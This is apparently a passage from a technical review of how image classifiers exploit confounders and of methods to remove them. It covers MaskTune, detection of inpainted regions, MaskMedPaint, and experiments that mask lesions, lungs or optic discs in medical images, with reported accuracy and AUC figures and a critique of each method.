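If every training image is edited, the presence of an edit can't help a network predict the label. In *MaskTune*, Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues (2022) edit every image without knowing what the confounder is. They train a network normally, compute an attribution map for each training image, and set the most influential pixels to zero. They then train the network on the masked images for one more epoch (one pass through the data) at a low learning rate. Because the pixels it relied on most are hidden, the network has to use other features. Training for more than one extra epoch, or at a higher learning rate, made the network lose what it had learned before.

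The first test of MaskTune used handwritten digits in two classes, 0–4 and 5–9. In training, 99% of the first class and 1% of the second had a blue square in the top left corner. In the biased test, every digit in the second class had the square and none in the first did. MaskTune reached 98.3% accuracy on this test, while masking a random window in each image reached 59.1%. Both methods edited every image, so the gain must come from where MaskTune placed its masks. Filling the masked corner with zeros probably also left little trace, because these digits normally have a black background.

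With two colored patches as confounders, one round of masking raised accuracy on the biased test only from 18.6%, the result of ordinary training, to 24.7%. A second round, added on top of the first masks, raised it to 97.0%. When each round started again from the unmasked images, two rounds reached only 30.7%, presumably because the patch masked in the first round was visible again and the network could go back to using it.

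MaskTune's results on photographs were good but less dramatic. CelebA is a set of celebrity portraits in which blond men make up only 0.85% of the training images. MaskTune raised worst-group accuracy for hair color on this set from 47.2% to 78.0%, while average accuracy fell from 95.6% to 91.3%. On a corrected version of Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 80.8% to 86.4%. On ImageNet, where nobody had identified a particular confounder, overall accuracy fell slightly, from 78.9% to 78.2%.

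Even when every image is masked, the masks can still differ by class. They come from attribution maps, and Rong and colleagues found that such masks can reveal the class on their own. If the attribution maps highlight a sticker in benign images and the mole itself in malignant ones, the hole will be beside the mole in benign images and on top of it in malignant ones. The short second training limits how thoroughly a network can learn this clue but does not remove it.

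The most influential region of an image may be valid evidence. *Decompose-and-Compose* (Noohdani, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) measured where ordinary networks focused. On Waterbirds, the bird received higher attribution than the background, so MaskTune would mainly hide the bird. The Dominoes dataset pairs a picture of a car or truck with a handwritten 0 or 1 that matches the label 90% of the time. But on this dataset, the digit received higher attribution than the vehicle.

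Noohdani and colleagues found that MaskTune lowered worst-group accuracy on Dominoes from 72.8% to 65.8%, although it should have done better there. One possible reason is that the masks still revealed the digit, for example if a 0 left a wider hole than a 1. MaskTune helped on Waterbirds in the test by Taghanaki and colleagues, perhaps because hiding part of a bird makes the network learn the rest of it. Knowing whether the mask covers the confounder is evidently not enough to predict whether MaskTune will help.

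The supplement to *Decompose-and-Compose* tests more directly which region to keep. The method combines the part of one image that it treats as valid with the rest of an image from another class. When it treated the most influential region as valid, worst-group accuracy on validation images was 88.4% for Waterbirds but 19.6% for Dominoes. When it treated that region as the confounder, the figures were 22.6% and 89.2%. A wrong choice can therefore greatly reduce worst-group accuracy, and checking the choice this way requires validation images with known confounders.

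The size of the mask also has to suit the dataset. Taghanaki and colleagues usually masked pixels more than two standard deviations above the map's mean, and they warn that large masks can destroy useful signals. *Efficient Bias Mitigation Without Privileged Information* (2024) re-ran MaskTune and tuned this threshold separately for each dataset. The threshold chosen for Waterbirds was the mean itself, which masks a large part of the picture, and much of the masked area is likely to be the bird.

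## Detection studies: whether inpainted regions can be told from real ones

An inpainted region can become a shortcut only if a network can tell it from an ordinary part of a picture. Forensic researchers measure this to catch faked photographs. They train detectors to separate edited images from real ones, or to mark the edited region. Their results give a rough idea of how much a skin classifier could learn from the inpainted patch where a sticker used to be.

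Whether a program can locate an inpainted region depends largely on what happened to the pixels outside the mask. The edit formula leaves them unchanged, and forensic papers call the result a spliced image. Many diffusion tools instead return a fully regenerated image, in which the model has redrawn every pixel, although the part outside the mask looks the same to a person. In *TGIF*, Mareen, Karageorgiou and colleagues (2024) built a dataset of about 75,000 edited images of both kinds. Programs that locate edits worked on the spliced images but failed on the regenerated ones. Programs that detect synthetic images could flag a regenerated image as fake but couldn't show where the edit was.

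### How encoding and decoding mark the whole image

Stable Diffusion and most other current inpainters are latent diffusion models. An encoder compresses the image, the diffusion model fills the hole in the compressed version, and a decoder turns the result back into pixels. The encoder and decoder together are called a variational autoencoder (VAE).

The compression is severe. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the compressed version has 4 numbers for every 8 × 8 block of pixels, and such a block contains 192 color values. Shapes and colors mostly survive, but there is no room for the fine random grain that a camera sensor adds to every photograph. Training pushes the decoder toward the average of all the images that would compress to the same numbers z, and random grain largely cancels out in an average. The law of total variance expresses the loss:

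Var(x) = Var(E[x|z]) + E[Var(x|z)]

The left side is the variation in real photographs. If the decoder returns exactly that average, the first term on the right is the variation in its output. The second term is the variation missing from z, so the output has less variation than the original, mostly in the finest detail. Real decoders are also trained for other goals, such as sharp-looking images, so the equation is only approximate for them.

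The decoder redraws the entire picture, so the loss extends far beyond the mask. Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026), in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, measured how inpainting changed the mix of coarse and fine detail outside the mask. Encoding and decoding a photograph without inpainting reproduced 97.3% of that change. A linear classifier given only this mix from outside the mask separated real images from inpainted ones with an AUC of 0.941.

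### Pasting the original pixels back

This can be fixed by copying the original pixels back over everything outside the mask, as the edit formula specifies. Nebioglu and colleagues did this for 30,000 inpainted images and compared several combinations of real and redrawn parts. The table shows how often Corvi2023, a detector that relies on fine-detail patterns, classified each kind of image as fake.

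| Image | Generated content in the mask | Redrawn background | Called fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photograph | no | no | 1% |
| Real photograph, encoded and decoded | no | yes | 91% |
| Inpainted image | yes | yes | 89% |
| Inpainted image, original pixels pasted back inside the mask | no | yes | 88% |
| Inpainted image, original pixels pasted back outside the mask | yes | no | 11% |
| Image from RePaint, a diffusion model that works directly on pixels | yes | no | 10% |

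The detector evidently responded to the redrawn background and hardly at all to the generated content. Other detectors had the same weakness. On equal numbers of real and edited images, the accuracy of two commercial services fell from over 90% to about 55% when the original background was restored. Accuracy was 53% to 62% across seven ways of treating the border between original and generated pixels, so a visible seam was not the main clue either.

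Pasting removes the trace only outside the mask. The fill still comes from the decoder and lacks natural grain. A tool's settings also determine whether it pastes at all. Corvi2023 reached 95.1% accuracy with the default settings of Diffusers, a popular software library, but only 56.7% with an option that preserves the background and 58.1% with Photoshop's Generative Fill. A researcher who removes stickers with the default settings may therefore leave the trace in every pixel of the edited pictures, including those of the mole.

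### How visible the fill is on its own

A ready-made detector's failure on spliced images is weak evidence that their fills are safe. The detector learned to use one set of clues, whereas a classifier retrained on filled images can learn to use whatever clues they contain. Nebioglu and colleagues also trained four ordinary networks to separate real images from edited ones, which is closer to a skin classifier's situation. The table gives the networks' accuracy in percent, where guessing gives 50.

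| Network | Trained and tested on regenerated images | Trained on regenerated, tested on spliced | Trained and tested on spliced images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 98.4 | 59.8 | 75.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 97.3 | 55.7 | 71.2 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 95.2 | 56.7 | 67.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | 81.9 | 60.3 | 63.0 |

An accuracy of 71% is poor for a forensic tool, but a network can still benefit from learning an unreliable shortcut. If a network recognized filled stickers in the ISIC images as well as this ResNet-50 recognized edits, its yes-or-no output would carry about 0.077 bits of information about the diagnosis for regenerated images and about 0.012 bits for spliced ones. The gray fill, by comparison, carries 0.095 bits. Pasting the original pixels back would therefore remove most of the leaked information that a network could use, though the exact figures depend on how closely sticker fills resemble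 the edits in this benchmark.

Those edits were mostly small, with half of the masks covering about 4% of the picture or less. An EfficientNet trained only on crops of the masked region classified such crops with 88.7% accuracy. The fill therefore contains clear traces, and a network given the whole picture seems to miss many of them.

B-Free, a detector trained on real images paired with redrawn copies of the same content, also did better than the headline result suggests. It flagged 51% of the spliced images with masks of 5% or less, compared with 95% of the regenerated ones. B-Free called only 2% or 3% of real photographs fake, so the 51% is far better than guessing, although Nebioglu and colleagues describe it as chance.

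Detection improves further when the training data show where the fill is. In *DinoLizer*, Doi, Itier and colleagues (2025) trained a vision transformer to sort small patches into three classes: real, inpainted, and redrawn by the autoencoder but otherwise unchanged. With only two classes, the redrawn background would count as "not inpainted" even though it carries the same decoder traces as the fill. Adding the third class raised the average overlap between the marked and true regions from 0.51 to 0.55, where 1 is a perfect match.

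On their own dataset, the overlap was 0.66 for spliced images and 0.45 for regenerated ones. TruFor, an earlier program that looks for regions whose noise differs from the rest of the image, scored 0.63 and 0.11. The low score on regenerated images makes sense because regeneration changes the noise everywhere. This makes it easier to tell that an image has been through an inpainter but harder to tell which region was filled. If fills occur in only one class, a classifier can exploit them by detecting that an image has been inpainted, without locating the filled region.

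People often miss these edits. In a study by Nebioglu and colleagues, 153 participants labelled 63.8% of regenerated images and 56.2% of spliced images as edited, but also 28.4% of real photographs. Inspecting inpainted images by eye is therefore a poor test for artifacts that reveal the inpainting.

### Inpainters that a detector has not seen

Forensic researchers worry about whether a detector works on inpainters absent from its training data. A classifier trained on images with inpainted stickers does not have this problem, because it trains on the same fills that it might exploit. Transfer between inpainters still matters, since a researcher cannot hide the edits by using several inpainters if they all leave similar traces.

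The trace of encoding and decoding is also detectable in images from newer models. Corvi2023 reached 95.1% accuracy on regenerated images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, 91.7% on those from the later SDXL, and 88.2% on those from FLUX.1, a newer model that keeps 16 numbers per block instead of 4. The newer models changed the background less, and their images were harder to detect. When the original background was restored, accuracy was between 54.9% and 57.1% for all three.

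Traces in the fill transfer less well to unfamiliar inpainters. In the same study, the best mixture of training images gave EfficientNet 69.4% accuracy on spliced images from familiar inpainters but 58.6% on those from FLUX.1. *DinoLizer* had more success with the help of location labels and reached an overlap score of 0.74 on spliced images from GLIDE, an older diffusion model not used in its training data.

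*DiffusionPrint* (2026) learns a fingerprint of diffusion inpainting that programs for locating edits can use in place of an older fingerprint based on camera noise. Although trained only on Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL, it beat the older fingerprint on images from FLUX models. This is better evidence that different inpainters leave a shared trace than a high score on the training inpainters would be, especially because the largest gains came with randomly placed masks, which were also absent from training.

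The shape and position of the masks can distort such results. In *TGIF2*, Mareen, Karageorgiou and colleagues (2026) added FLUX.1 images and random masks to their earlier dataset. Existing detectors did worse on the FLUX.1 images. Further training on regenerated images helped programs locate edits, but the random masks showed that the programs had partly learned to expect edits where objects are. Enlarging the images with a generative program considerably weakened the traces of editing.

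GAN inpainters have received less attention in the newest work. In *Detecting Localized Deepfakes*, Pandolfini, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) tested detectors trained only on fully synthetic images. One test set, BR-Gen, contains images edited with two GAN-type inpainters, LaMa and MAT, and three diffusion-based ones. A ResNet-50 scored an AUC of 0.64 on it, and DINOv3, a large vision transformer, scored 0.86. The masks covered 56% of the image on average, far more than a sticker usually would, and the detectors were more reliable on medium and large edits than on small ones.

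These studies mostly use everyday photographs, and many of the edits fill the hole with a new object. Filling it with plain skin could leave fewer or different traces. None of the studies tested the inpainting network that Nauta and colleagues tuned on skin images.

### When a detectable fill does harm

A detectable fill harms a classifier only if the fill correlates with the label and the classifier learns to use it. In Roder and Schweighofer's background swaps, even an obvious fill did not indicate the class. But if only the ISIC images containing stickers were inpainted, every inpainted image would be benign, so the fill would indicate the class.

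Detection studies cannot show whether a classifier trained for another task will pick up the clue, because their networks are trained only to tell edited images from real ones. A skin classifier can also learn from the mole, and it may rely on that if the mole is easier to use than faint traces of a decoder. The trace that regeneration leaves over the whole picture seems the more dangerous kind, since three of the four networks above learned it almost perfectly within a few passes through the data.

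Encoding and decoding every training image, with or without a sticker, would equalize this trace, but it would also soften the fine texture of every mole, and photographs in the clinic would not have gone through the same process. Pasting the original pixels back outside the fill avoids both problems, so only the filled region differs from the original photograph. Decoy edits with the same inpainter can then make fills equally common in benign and malignant images.

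### Red herrings in change detection

In *ViewDelta*, Varghese, Gao and Hoskere (2024) used decoys against inpainting traces in a different task. They trained a network to compare two pictures of a scene and mark the changes described in a text prompt, such as missing cars. Labeled real pairs are expensive to collect, so they made 501,153 artificial ones. In each pair, they used LaMa to paint objects out of one picture and labeled those regions as changes. A network could do well on these pairs by marking every region with traces of LaMa, without comparing the pictures or using the prompt.

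To prevent this, they inpainted up to ten further regions in the same picture and left them out of the change label. They called these regions "red herrings" and chose them from objects not named in the prompt. The candidate outlines had no class labels, so they used the program that had located the requested objects, set to a low confidence threshold, to reject any region that might belong to a requested class. If the prompt names cars and LaMa has also removed a bench, the network has to identify which object was removed from each region.

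The control makes traces of inpainting a weaker clue, but they remain useful. In the artificial pairs, every labeled change is inpainted, so traces of LaMa still narrow the search. In about 12% of the pairs, the prompt asks for all changes, so every inpainted region belongs in the answer and none can be a red herring. With stickers, the right number of decoys can entirely remove the clue given by the presence of fill.

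### Class cues that remain outside the fill

A network that still identifies the class after inpainting may be using the rest of the picture rather than the fill. In *Corner Cases*, Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025) removed the labeled objects from ImageNet photographs and gave the remaining backgrounds to ConvNeXt-Base, a convolutional network trained on ordinary images. For some classes, including snorkel, volleyball, gondola and geyser, the network often still predicted the correct class. Accuracy tended to be higher for classes whose objects were small or off-center, though the correlation was weak.

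To remove each object, they gave its bounding box to Segment Anything, a program that outlines objects, and widened the resulting mask with a 15-pixel kernel, which adds about seven pixels on each side. LaMa then filled the hole. They widened the mask to avoid edge effects, which could arise if a rim of the object remained around the hole. They report no results for unwidened masks, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

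They also pasted each object back onto inpainted backgrounds at different sizes. A ResNet-50 recognized 45.8% of small centered objects (56 × 56 pixels in a 224 × 224 image) on their own background but only 11.8% on a background from another class. For objects twice as wide, the figures were 72.4% and 55.9%. Both helpful cues in the original background and misleading cues in the new one contribute to each gap.

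Neither result is likely to come from a learned association between LaMa's traces and a class, because these networks were not trained on inpainted images. However, the shape of the filled area may suggest the object, and the method does not remove objects that lack a bounding box. Fatima and colleagues compared the boxes with those from another detection program and found good agreement overall, but the average overlap was below 0.8 for 139 of the 1,000 classes. In a sticker study, a classifier's accuracy on images with the mole painted out does not prove that the fill leaks the label, because lighting, skin and other objects can also indicate it.

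### MaskMedPaint

Jin, Gerych and Ghassemi (2024), in *MaskMedPaint*, used diffusion inpainting to change everything except the region that matters for the diagnosis. The method needs labeled training images, called the source, and about 100 unlabeled images from the setting where the classifier should work, called the target. It has three steps:

1. Fine-tune Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the source images, with the class name in each text prompt, so that the model learns what benign and malignant lesions look like.
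2. Cut the lesion out of each target image, fill the hole with LaMa, and fine-tune the diffusion model on the resulting backgrounds. The prompts contain a placeholder word that comes to stand for the target style.
3. Protect the lesion in each source image with a mask and let the diffusion model repaint the rest. The prompt contains both the class name and the placeholder.

A DenseNet121 classifier then trains on both the original and repainted images and is tested on real ones. In the skin data, all 228 malignant training images had a ruler and none of the 811 benign ones did, while the target images had the reverse pairing. Waterbirds had a similar split between birds and backgrounds. In iWildCam, a collection of wildlife-camera photographs, the target images differed in color or time of day. The chest X-rays came from two hospital collections.

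The table gives results on target images in percent, with source-image results in parentheses. The X-ray figures are AUCs and the others are accuracies. LADS, the closest competitor on several tests, adjusts a CLIP model's internal representation of the images rather than editing pixels.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Everything else masked | LADS | MaskMedPaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 26.4 (91.6) | 31.0 (75.0) | 73.2 (96.7) | 57.1 (91.9) |
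| iWildCam, grayscale to color | 28.6 (98.0) | 20.2 (28.0) | 50.8 (95.2) | 39.9 (96.9) |
| iWildCam, night to day | 17.0 (97.1) | 17.4 (32.4) | 20.4 (85.8) | 33.3 (92.8) |
| ISIC 2018, rulers | 14.6 (93.0) | 38.5 (67.1) | 18.3 (88.3) | 34.4 (74.6) |
| Chest X-rays | 49.0 (71.4) | 45.9 (65.1) | 52.1 (70.3) | 54.6 (70.6) |

MaskMedPaint raised target performance on all five tests, but overall accuracy on the skin images barely changed, from 53.8% with ordinary training to 54.5%. The skin test set has 140 source and 140 target images, so overall accuracy is the average of source and target accuracy. The classifier relied less on rulers but did not become noticeably better at recognizing melanoma, and it still got most target images wrong. A classifier trained on real images of both kinds averaged 68.5%. On Waterbirds, overall accuracy rose from 59.0% to 74.5%, and adding 2,500 repainted images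 helped about as much as adding 100 real target images.

The repainting only partly reversed which images had rulers. According to a separate classifier, it added rulers to 39.3% of the benign images and removed them from 46.9% of the malignant ones. If every original contributed one repainted copy, about 77% of the malignant images and 20% of the benign ones in the combined training set would have a ruler. The ruler would therefore remain a useful clue to malignancy, which may explain much of the weak result.

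The design partly controls for traces of the generator. Both classes receive repainted copies, so if the copies are equally common in each class, a trace of Stable Diffusion does not by itself indicate a diagnosis. The test images are real, so a classifier cannot raise its score by detecting these traces.

The class name in the prompt is a bigger concern because it gives the diagnosis to a model whose training images showed malignant lesions only beside rulers. The model could paint slightly different skin around malignant lesions or add rulers to them more often. Among the repainted images, 53.1% of malignant ones had a ruler, compared with 39.3% of benign ones. Stable Diffusion also redraws the protected lesion when it decodes the image, and Jin and colleagues do not mention pasting the original back.

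Leaving the class name out of the prompt in the third step would stop the diagnosis from directly influencing the fill. To test whether the name does harm, a researcher could cover the lesions in the repainted images with masks of one fixed size and train a network to predict the diagnosis from the surroundings, once on images made with class names in the prompts and once on images made without them. If the network did better on the images made with class names, the prompt would be leaking the label into the background.

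## Medical images with the diagnostic region hidden

A classifier trained on skin photographs with the mole blacked out can do much better than guessing, even though dermatologists diagnose mainly from the mole. The black shape may reveal the mole's outline or size, or rulers, stickers and other confounders may still be visible. The surrounding skin may also contain valid evidence about the diagnosis.

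### Hiding a mole in stages

Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019), in *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, blacked out progressively more of each of 2,594 ISIC images of melanomas and two kinds of benign growth. They trained and tested Inception-v4, a convolutional network, on images edited the same way, so the black areas in the test images were not new to it.

The mildest edit turned every pixel within the lesion's outline black. This removed color and texture but left the silhouette, and doctors look at how irregular a lesion's border is. The next edit therefore covered the whole lesion with a black box. The box was still bigger for bigger lesions, and melanomas tend to be larger than benign lesions. The last edit made the box at least 250 × 250 pixels in a 299 × 299 image, about 70% of the picture, so that small and medium-sized lesions all got the same-sized box.

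They also trained the network on all the ISIC images and tested it on 872 images from the Interactive Atlas of Dermoscopy, a teaching collection. A year later, Bissoto, Valle and Avila (2020), in *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?*, repeated both experiments after replacing the background of every picture with the average of all the training images. The table gives the mean AUC over ten runs.

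| Lesion | ISIC, original background | ISIC, identical background | Atlas, original background | Atlas, identical background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | 0.863 | 0.815 | 0.835 | 0.771 |
| Blacked out within its outline | 0.773 | 0.727 | 0.723 | 0.690 |
| Under a box | 0.771 | 0.670 | 0.713 | 0.672 |
| Under a box of about 70% | 0.711 | 0.598 | 0.715 | 0.641 |

Even with the largest box, the network scored 0.711 on ISIC. Bissoto and colleagues point out that 157 German dermatologists scored 0.67 with the lesions fully visible. The dermatologists judged a different set of 100 images, so the comparison is rough. On completely black images, the network scored 0.5, as expected.

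With the largest box, the AUC was about the same on the Atlas (0.715), where a clue found only in ISIC would not help. Stickers cannot explain this result, because the Atlas images have none. Bissoto and colleagues suspect that the two collections share biases from the way the photographs were taken.

### What the black shape gives away

When the lesion is hidden and the background is identical, two images differ only in the black shape covering the lesion. The AUCs of 0.727, 0.670 and 0.598 on ISIC therefore measure how much a network can learn from that shape alone.

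Covering the lesion's border seemed to make no difference to the AUC with the original backgrounds (0.773 against 0.771), but lowered it by 0.057 with identical backgrounds. The border is therefore informative, but the original backgrounds apparently provided a substitute for it.

The 2019 paper slightly overstated its case in arguing that the largest box leaves nothing that doctors' diagnostic rules could use. A lesion that needs a larger box still gets one, so the very largest lesions remain recognizable. The box is also centered on the lesion, so its position varies. On ISIC, these clues alone raise the AUC 0.098 above chance, compared with 0.211 when the surroundings are visible too. AUCs do not add exactly, but about half of the network's advantage over guessing on ISIC seems to come from the surroundings. On the Atlas, the box alone accounts for a larger part, 0.141 out of 0.215.

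Size is legitimate evidence in a clinic, where a doctor can measure a lesion in millimeters. It is less reliable in a photograph because, as Bissoto and colleagues note, no guideline keeps lesion sizes comparable between images. A large black shape could mean a large lesion or a close-up. If photographers zoom in more on suspicious lesions, the size of the shape is partly a confounder.

The position of a lesion can also be a clue. Bissoto and colleagues found that one of their networks, trained on boxes with identical backgrounds, represented pictures that had originally contained stickers as similar, even though the stickers were no longer visible. It did so seemingly because the lesions in those pictures were off to the left. Painting over a sticker doesn't move the lesion, so this clue would remain even if the fill were perfect.

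In *Improving Lesion Detection by exploring bias on Skin Lesion dataset* (2020), Trivedi, Muppalla and colleagues extended the 2019 experiments with masks that follow the lesion's shape. They used HAM10000, a set of 10,015 skin images, and made the masks with Otsu's method, which picks the brightness threshold that best separates dark pixels from light ones. They cleaned up the masks and widened them by various amounts. A VGG16 network reached 82.2% accuracy on unedited photographs and 80.88% on the masks alone. When they applied the masks to the photographs, accuracy was between 80.06% and 81.7%.

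They conclude that networks do no better with shape-preserving masks than with images without clinically meaningful information, and they take this as a strong sign that the networks rely on spurious correlations. They also call for better segmentation and propose a GAN to provide it.

The results do not support the claim about spurious correlations. All four mask-only runs scored exactly 80.88%, although the masks differed greatly. A network that labeled every image benign would get the same score with any masks. Trivedi and colleagues report neither an AUC nor the share of benign images, either of which could help rule this out. Their experiment therefore cannot show whether the masks revealed the diagnosis, or even whether the network learned much from the unedited photographs.

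### X-rays without lungs and eyes without the optic disc

In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) hid the relevant region in some images and kept only that region in others. For chest X-rays, they used 93,203 images from the Spanish collection PadChest and trained a DenseNet-121, another convolutional network, to recognize five conditions. One version of the images was unedited. Two hid the lungs, either along their outline or under a bounding box, and two showed only the lungs, cut out in the same two ways. The box removes the shape of the lungs but also encloses the heart.

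Every network did well on the kind of image it was trained on. For effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, the AUCs were between 0.85 and 0.93. For pneumonia, the network trained with the box over the lungs still reached 0.74. A network trained on the boxes alone would be needed to measure how much their size and proportions contribute to these scores.

For all five conditions, the network trained on unedited X-rays did better on images without the lungs than on images of the lungs alone. When the images showed only the lungs, cut out along their outline, its performance was close to chance or worse for effusion, pneumonia and atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue). Sourget and colleagues take this as further evidence of spurious correlations.

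Missingness bias could also explain much of this result, because a pair of lungs on a black background looks very unlike a normal X-ray. Sourget and colleagues compared the network's internal representations of the altered images with those of the originals, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The similarity was 0.76 for lungs alone and 0.90 for images without lungs. The networks trained on lungs alone did not have this problem, so the cut-out lungs do contain usable evidence.

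Sourget and colleagues also enlarged the masks step by step. For most conditions, performance on images without lungs fell most sharply only when the mask covered most of the picture. Results for images of the lungs alone came close to those for whole X-rays only when the images included a wide margin around the lungs. The network was evidently using areas near the lungs and sometimes the edges of the image, but enlarging the masks cannot show whether those areas contain confounders or valid evidence.

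The eye images gave results closer to what a doctor would expect. The task was to detect glaucoma in 1,345 photographs of the back of the eye from the Chákṣu dataset. The relevant region is the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. In glaucoma, the hollow at the center of the disc (the cup) takes up more of the disc. The table gives the AUC of networks trained and tested on the same kind of image.

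| Visible part of the image | AUC for glaucoma |
|---|---|
| Everything | 0.68 |
| Only the disc, cut out along its outline | 0.78 |
| Only the disc, cut out with a box | 0.64 |
| Everything except the disc, hidden along its outline | 0.58 |
| Everything except the disc, hidden by a box | 0.44 |

Without the disc, the networks performed close to chance. However, the best result came from the disc's exact outline, and replacing the outline with a box lowered the result by 0.14. The outline may have helped because it shows the disc's size, which is not a sign of glaucoma on its own.

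Sourget and colleagues tested this by enlarging the masks for only one class. When they enlarged the visible area in glaucoma images, the network trained on cut-out discs reached an AUC of 1.0 at the smallest enlargement. The network evidently responded to the mask, though perhaps not only to its size, because a larger cut-out also reveals a ring of tissue that was hidden during training. The test shows that changing the mask can mislead this network, but not how much of the original AUC of 0.78 came from disc size.

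### Keeping only the lesion or the lungs

Blacking out the whole background of an image may be a simple way to remove the confounders there. In *The Effects of Skin Lesion Segmentation*, Mahbod, Tschandl and colleagues (2020) tested how this affects melanoma classification. They trained EfficientNet-B0, a small convolutional network, on 2,150 images from ISIC's 2017 challenge and tested it on 600 more, of which 117 showed melanomas. Experts had outlined the lesions by hand for one series of tests, and a segmentation network outlined those in the test images for the other. The table gives the AUC for melanoma.

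| Input | Hand-drawn masks | Automatic masks |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited image, no mask | 0.872 | 0.872 |
| Background black | 0.825 | 0.790 |
| Background black, image cropped to the lesion | 0.875 | 0.850 |
| Image cropped to the lesion | 0.864 | 0.871 |
| Image cropped with a margin | 0.894 | 0.887 |
| Unedited image with the mask as an extra channel | 0.872 | 0.812 |

Blacking out the background with hand-drawn masks lowered the AUC by a statistically significant 0.047. At the standard threshold of 0.5, specificity hardly changed, but sensitivity to melanoma fell from 67.5% to 59.0%, so the network missed about ten more of the 117 melanomas.

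Mahbod and colleagues conclude that removing all the background harms classification. But the drop in performance disappeared when they also cropped the image to the lesion and enlarged it, which gave an AUC of 0.875 with no surrounding skin. The missing skin therefore cannot fully explain the drop. The network may have had trouble with small lesions in large black fields, or the enlarged lesions may have shown details that made up for the missing skin.

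Cropping the image to 1.4 times the lesion's width and height gave the highest AUC. The improvement for melanoma could be due to chance (p = 0.09 with hand-drawn masks), but the AUC for seborrheic keratosis, one of the benign growths, rose significantly, from 0.951 to 0.967. A narrow band of surrounding skin may well be useful. Celebi and colleagues, cited by Mahbod and colleagues, found that a lesion's color relative to the surrounding skin is an important feature, and a network cannot make that comparison if the skin is blacked out.

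The last row of the table provides unusually clear evidence that a network can depend on a mask. The network received the complete images, with the mask as an additional input. When automatic masks replaced hand-drawn ones, the AUC fell from 0.872 to 0.812 and sensitivity from 58.1% to 36.7%. The network had presumably learned to use details of the hand-drawn outlines that the automatic ones lacked.

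Bissoto and colleagues removed the background in another way, by making it identical in all images. With the lesion visible, this lowered the AUC by 0.048 on ISIC and by 0.064 on the Atlas. If the background had held only confounders specific to ISIC, removing it should have done little harm on the Atlas, so some of the lost information was useful in both collections. Part of the larger drop on the Atlas may be due to its masks, which were automatic and less accurate.

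In 2019, Bissoto and colleagues had also tried keeping only the parts of a lesion that experts had marked as containing diagnostic structures, such as a pigment network. On ISIC, this gave worse results than keeping only the skin around the lesion. The comparison shows how much a model can learn from the area around the lesion, but it doesn't prove that the structures are uninformative, because the expert markings were fairly coarse.

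Removing the background from chest X-rays seems to lower classification performance only slightly. In *MedSAM-based lung masking for multi-label chest X-ray classification*, Miao, Rehman and colleagues (2025) used MedSAM, a general segmentation program for medical images, to locate the lungs, then masked everything else. They compared a tight mask, a looser one with a wider margin, and no mask on 10,486 X-rays labeled for five abnormalities. The table gives the AUC averaged over five random splits of the data.

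| Network and finding | Whole X-ray | Loose mask | Tight mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, average of five | 0.794 | 0.792 | 0.786 |
| DenseNet-121, average of five | 0.783 | 0.782 | 0.777 |
| ResNet-50, pneumonia | 0.711 | 0.709 | 0.694 |
| DenseNet-121, pneumonia | 0.706 | 0.698 | 0.682 |
| ResNet-50, no abnormality | 0.772 | 0.791 | 0.769 |
| DenseNet-121, no abnormality | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.777 |

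The tight mask lowered performance by less than 0.01 on average but by about 0.02 for pneumonia. Miao and colleagues suggest that it removes useful context around the lungs. The loose mask recovered most of the loss. The masks made almost no difference for nodules, which are small round spots in the lung.

They also report that the loose mask made ResNet-50 significantly better at recognizing normal X-rays, and they recommend it for screening. DenseNet-121 showed no such gain, so the improvement may be specific to ResNet-50 or a chance result among several comparisons.

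They split the data by image rather than by patient, so X-rays of the same person could appear in both training and testing. They argue that this should not affect the comparison between masks, since all the networks used the same splits. But it might if patients from training are easier to recognize in a whole X-ray than in a masked one, for example by the shape of their shoulders. In that case, masking would reduce performance even less than the results suggest.

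A network's performance may drop only slightly when the background is masked, yet remain high when the lungs are hidden, because the network can do without a region if the same evidence appears elsewhere in the image.

### Telling the three explanations apart

To isolate the effect of the mask's shape, a researcher can train on the masks alone or give every image the same background, as Bissoto and colleagues did. The reverse control cuts an identical hole in every image, large enough to cover any lesion. The mask then carries no information, so any score above chance must come from the surroundings. The box of about 70% is close to this control, but its position still varies, and sometimes its size does too.

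An identical hole in every image would still leave confounders and valid evidence mixed together. With 90% of each image hidden, Bissoto and colleagues trained separate networks to detect seven confounders, including rulers, ink and hair. The AUCs ranged from 0.713 for gel bubbles to 0.979 for stickers. The confounders were therefore still detectable, but a network trained on diagnoses may not have used them. Each correlated only modestly with malignancy, so they would have to act in combination, or the cause could instead be subtler differences between cameras or clinics.

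Reversing the correlations is a more direct test. Bissoto and colleagues divided their images so that the confounders associated with one diagnosis in training were associated with the other in testing. A ResNet-18 trained on unedited images scored 0.447, worse than guessing, but giving every image an identical background raised this to 0.624. For Inception-v4, the score rose only from 0.526 to 0.558. On the Atlas images, the same edit lowered the AUC of ResNet-18 from 0.722 to 0.705 and that of Inception-v4 from 0.785 to 0.724. The background therefore seems to contain both misleading and useful information. Replacing it also leaves some confounders in place, because hair, gel bubbles and even rulers often overlap the lesion.

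Sourget and colleagues also predicted the five chest conditions from only the direction of the X-ray beam and the patient's birth year and sex. The AUCs ranged from 0.60 for pneumonia to 0.77 for cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart. An X-ray with the lungs hidden may still reveal all three details, so these confounders could explain part of the networks' success. They cannot explain all of it, because every network had higher AUCs on the kind of image it was trained on.

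An expert can check whether valid evidence remains by diagnosing the same edited images. Sourget and colleagues gave a radiology resident 75 X-rays, including some with the lungs masked out. The masked X-rays contained 35 cases of the five conditions, and the resident found two. Both were in images where the mask followed the lungs' outline, and one was an enlarged heart, which that mask leaves visible. This suggests that the networks relied mostly on something other than the signs a doctor would use. But one resident is a small sample, and the resident found even the unedited images difficult without knowing the direction of the beam. An expert's failure also does not prove that the evidence is invalid, because a network might detect real signs of disease that doctors have not learned to see.

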